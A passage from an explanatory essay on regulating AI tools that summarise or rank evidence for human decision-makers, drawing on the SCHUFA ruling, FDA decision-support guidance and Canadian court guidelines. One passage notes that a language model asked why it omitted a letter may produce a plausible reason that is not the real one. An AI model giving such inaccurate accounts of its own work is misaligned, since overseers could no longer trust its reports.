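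In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced the information that providers must register about exempt systems. Providers must still enter these systems in an EU database and document their assessments. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The draft guidelines give older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030. A benefits office could therefore use the ranking tool for years before those duties applied.

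### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, separately restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Having a person make the final decision might seem to let any organisation avoid this rule.

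The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused credit to the applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though SCHUFA seemed only to have prepared a decision that the lender then made.

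The CJEU had two main reasons for treating the credit score itself as a decision. First, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score largely determined the outcome. Second, treating the score as only a "preparatory act" would have left people without protection, according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell people the logic behind the score, and the bank could not have told them because it did not know. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the agency as well as the lender.

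The AI Act classifies a tool mainly by what its provider intends it to do, while under the SCHUFA ruling a tool's status under the GDPR depends on how people use its output. The same tool could therefore count as preparatory under the AI Act but as making decisions under the GDPR.

If the benefits tool gave each claimant a score out of 100, and officials refused nearly everyone below 40, the case would closely resemble SCHUFA. The ruling is much harder to apply to a summary or a ranking of documents, because neither openly favours a grant or a refusal, so nobody can count how often officials followed it. Yet the summary in the example leaves out the letter, which makes refusal look like the only reasonable answer. The claimant's lawyer could argue that the judges' reasoning therefore also applies to the summary. The office could reply that the ruling concerned a probability calculated about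 a person, and that its official was free to open the letter.

Even when a tool gives a score, officials' agreement with it does not prove that it influenced them. Officials might refuse most low-scoring claims because those claims are weak, just as doctors may have agreed with the PreA chatbot because it was right. An office could test for influence by showing officials the documents in ranked order for 200 randomly chosen claims and in date order for another 200. If officials refused about half the claims in one group, the trial could reliably detect a difference in refusal rates of about 14 percentage points. The judges did not require such a trial, but it would be better evidence than officials' own assurances about whether they draw strongly on a ranking.

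### Whether a doctor can review the basis for advice

American law exempts recommendations more readily. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, so the rules for devices don't apply to that software. The US Food and Drug Administration applies this exclusion using its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

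Software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, which rules out the chest X-ray system in the radiology experiment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, and it must support a health professional's decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth criterion, which is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation.

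The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, after critics argued that the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the law. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave a single specific answer as a device. The agency now plans not to enforce the device rules for such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Lawyers disagree about how far the revision goes. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the changes as more than minor and considers it unusual that the agency made them without public comment.

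The FDA has no authority over benefits claims, but a hospital could use a similar tool to summarise a patient's record, rank the evidence and recommend for or against surgery. Under the EU's benefits rules, such a tool would lose the preparatory exemption if it made a specific recommendation. In the United States, the hospital's tool might still fall outside the medical device rules if the surgeon could review the reasons for its advice.

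The American approach has a clear advantage because it lets the surgeon check whether the evidence supports the advice. The experiments with pilots suggest that wrong advice does more damage than wrong information, so it is reasonable to hold advice to a stricter standard. But the fourth criterion applies to the basis of a recommendation, and a summary that makes no recommendation may have no basis to explain. Even when there is a recommendation, the cited notes do not show a warning elsewhere in the record, so the surgeon would have to search the record themselves to review the advice fully.

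The criterion also concerns what the software is for, but users may use it for more than that, as some of Duke's staff did when they asked Scout for advice. A hospital that classified such a tool only by its search function would miss that use.

### Canadian judges and the rule against delegation

The first edition of the Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) opens with a preamble headed "No delegation of judicial decision-making". Eleven courts told the magazine Canadian Lawyer that the guidelines shaped how their judges approach generative AI.

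On 20 October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines on AI tools and digital evidence, including deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). A week later, Salyzyn (2026) devoted a column, *Summarize This?*, to summaries.

A ban on delegation makes clear who must sign the judgment, but it is much less clear about who may choose what the judge reads. Quebec's courts were more specific in September. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), their judges may use generative AI for certain supporting tasks, but it cannot replace legal reasoning, deliberation or the assessment of evidence.

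Suppose the claimant challenges the refusal in court, and the judge uses the same tool to prepare. Ranking the documents looks like assessing evidence, so Quebec's rules would probably forbid the judge to rely on the ranking. Summarizing them seems more like a supporting task, but it also involves assessing evidence if the tool leaves out the physiotherapist's letter as unimportant. To follow the rules, the judge would have to know which omissions were harmless, and could find out only by reading the file.

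In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger argues that the courts list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly. For summaries, a court could simply tell judges to send the summary to both sides before the hearing. Each side knows the file and has a strong reason to point out an omission that hurts its case. The judge would get two checkers for little extra work, an advantage that few benefits offices have.

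Judges already read memos from their law clerks, usually without showing them to the parties. A clerk's memo, like a language model's, can omit a decisive letter, but the judge can ask why the letter seemed unimportant and expect the clerk to remember reading it. A language model can generate a plausible reason when asked, but that may not be why it omitted the letter.

### Whether preparation deserves lighter rules

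The best argument for lighter rules is that delay and careless reading also harm people. A claimant who waits six months for a disability payment may fall behind on rent, and an official with the whole file may still overlook a physiotherapist's letter. The Scout trial suggests that a good tool can help with both problems. If every search or summary tool required the same paperwork as a high-risk system, some offices would go without one, and others would let staff paste files into public chatbots.

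The time saved could be used to improve decisions. Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a year and refuses 4,000. A tool that saves 20 minutes per claim frees about 3,300 hours. If a full reading takes 45 minutes, having a second official read every file due for refusal would take 3,000 hours. The second official would have a good chance of finding the letter, provided they had not already seen the summary. But an office under pressure is more likely to use the hours to clear its backlog, as the Chinese hospitals apparently used some of theirs to see more patients.

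Choosing which evidence an official sees can determine the outcome as much as recommending a decision, and it is harder to challenge. If an official follows a written recommendation to refuse, the claimant can ask for it and challenge its reasoning. But if the official never saw a letter describing the claimant's difficulty with stairs, they may write only that there was no evidence of it. The claimant might assume that the official had read the letter and disbelieved it. Barristers have raised similar concerns about asylum summaries in Britain.

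A single tool can also repeat the same mistake across a whole country. Some officials give too little weight to physiotherapists' letters, but a claimant who appeals may reach one who reads them more carefully. If every office uses a model that ranks such letters low, the official handling the appeal may start from the same summary and miss the same letter.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tools. An index or a duplicate detector that leaves every document in view should face light rules, because it gives the official little reason to skip anything important. A summary or ranking used in place of the file can change the substance of a decision, even if its provider didn't intend it to. Regulators should at least require the office to send the claimant the summary and the ranking before it refuses a claim, though they don't need to treat every such tool as an automated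 decision-maker. Some claimants would be too ill to respond, and corrections would take up officials' time, but the claimant in the example would need only a minute to notice that the physiotherapist's letter was missing.
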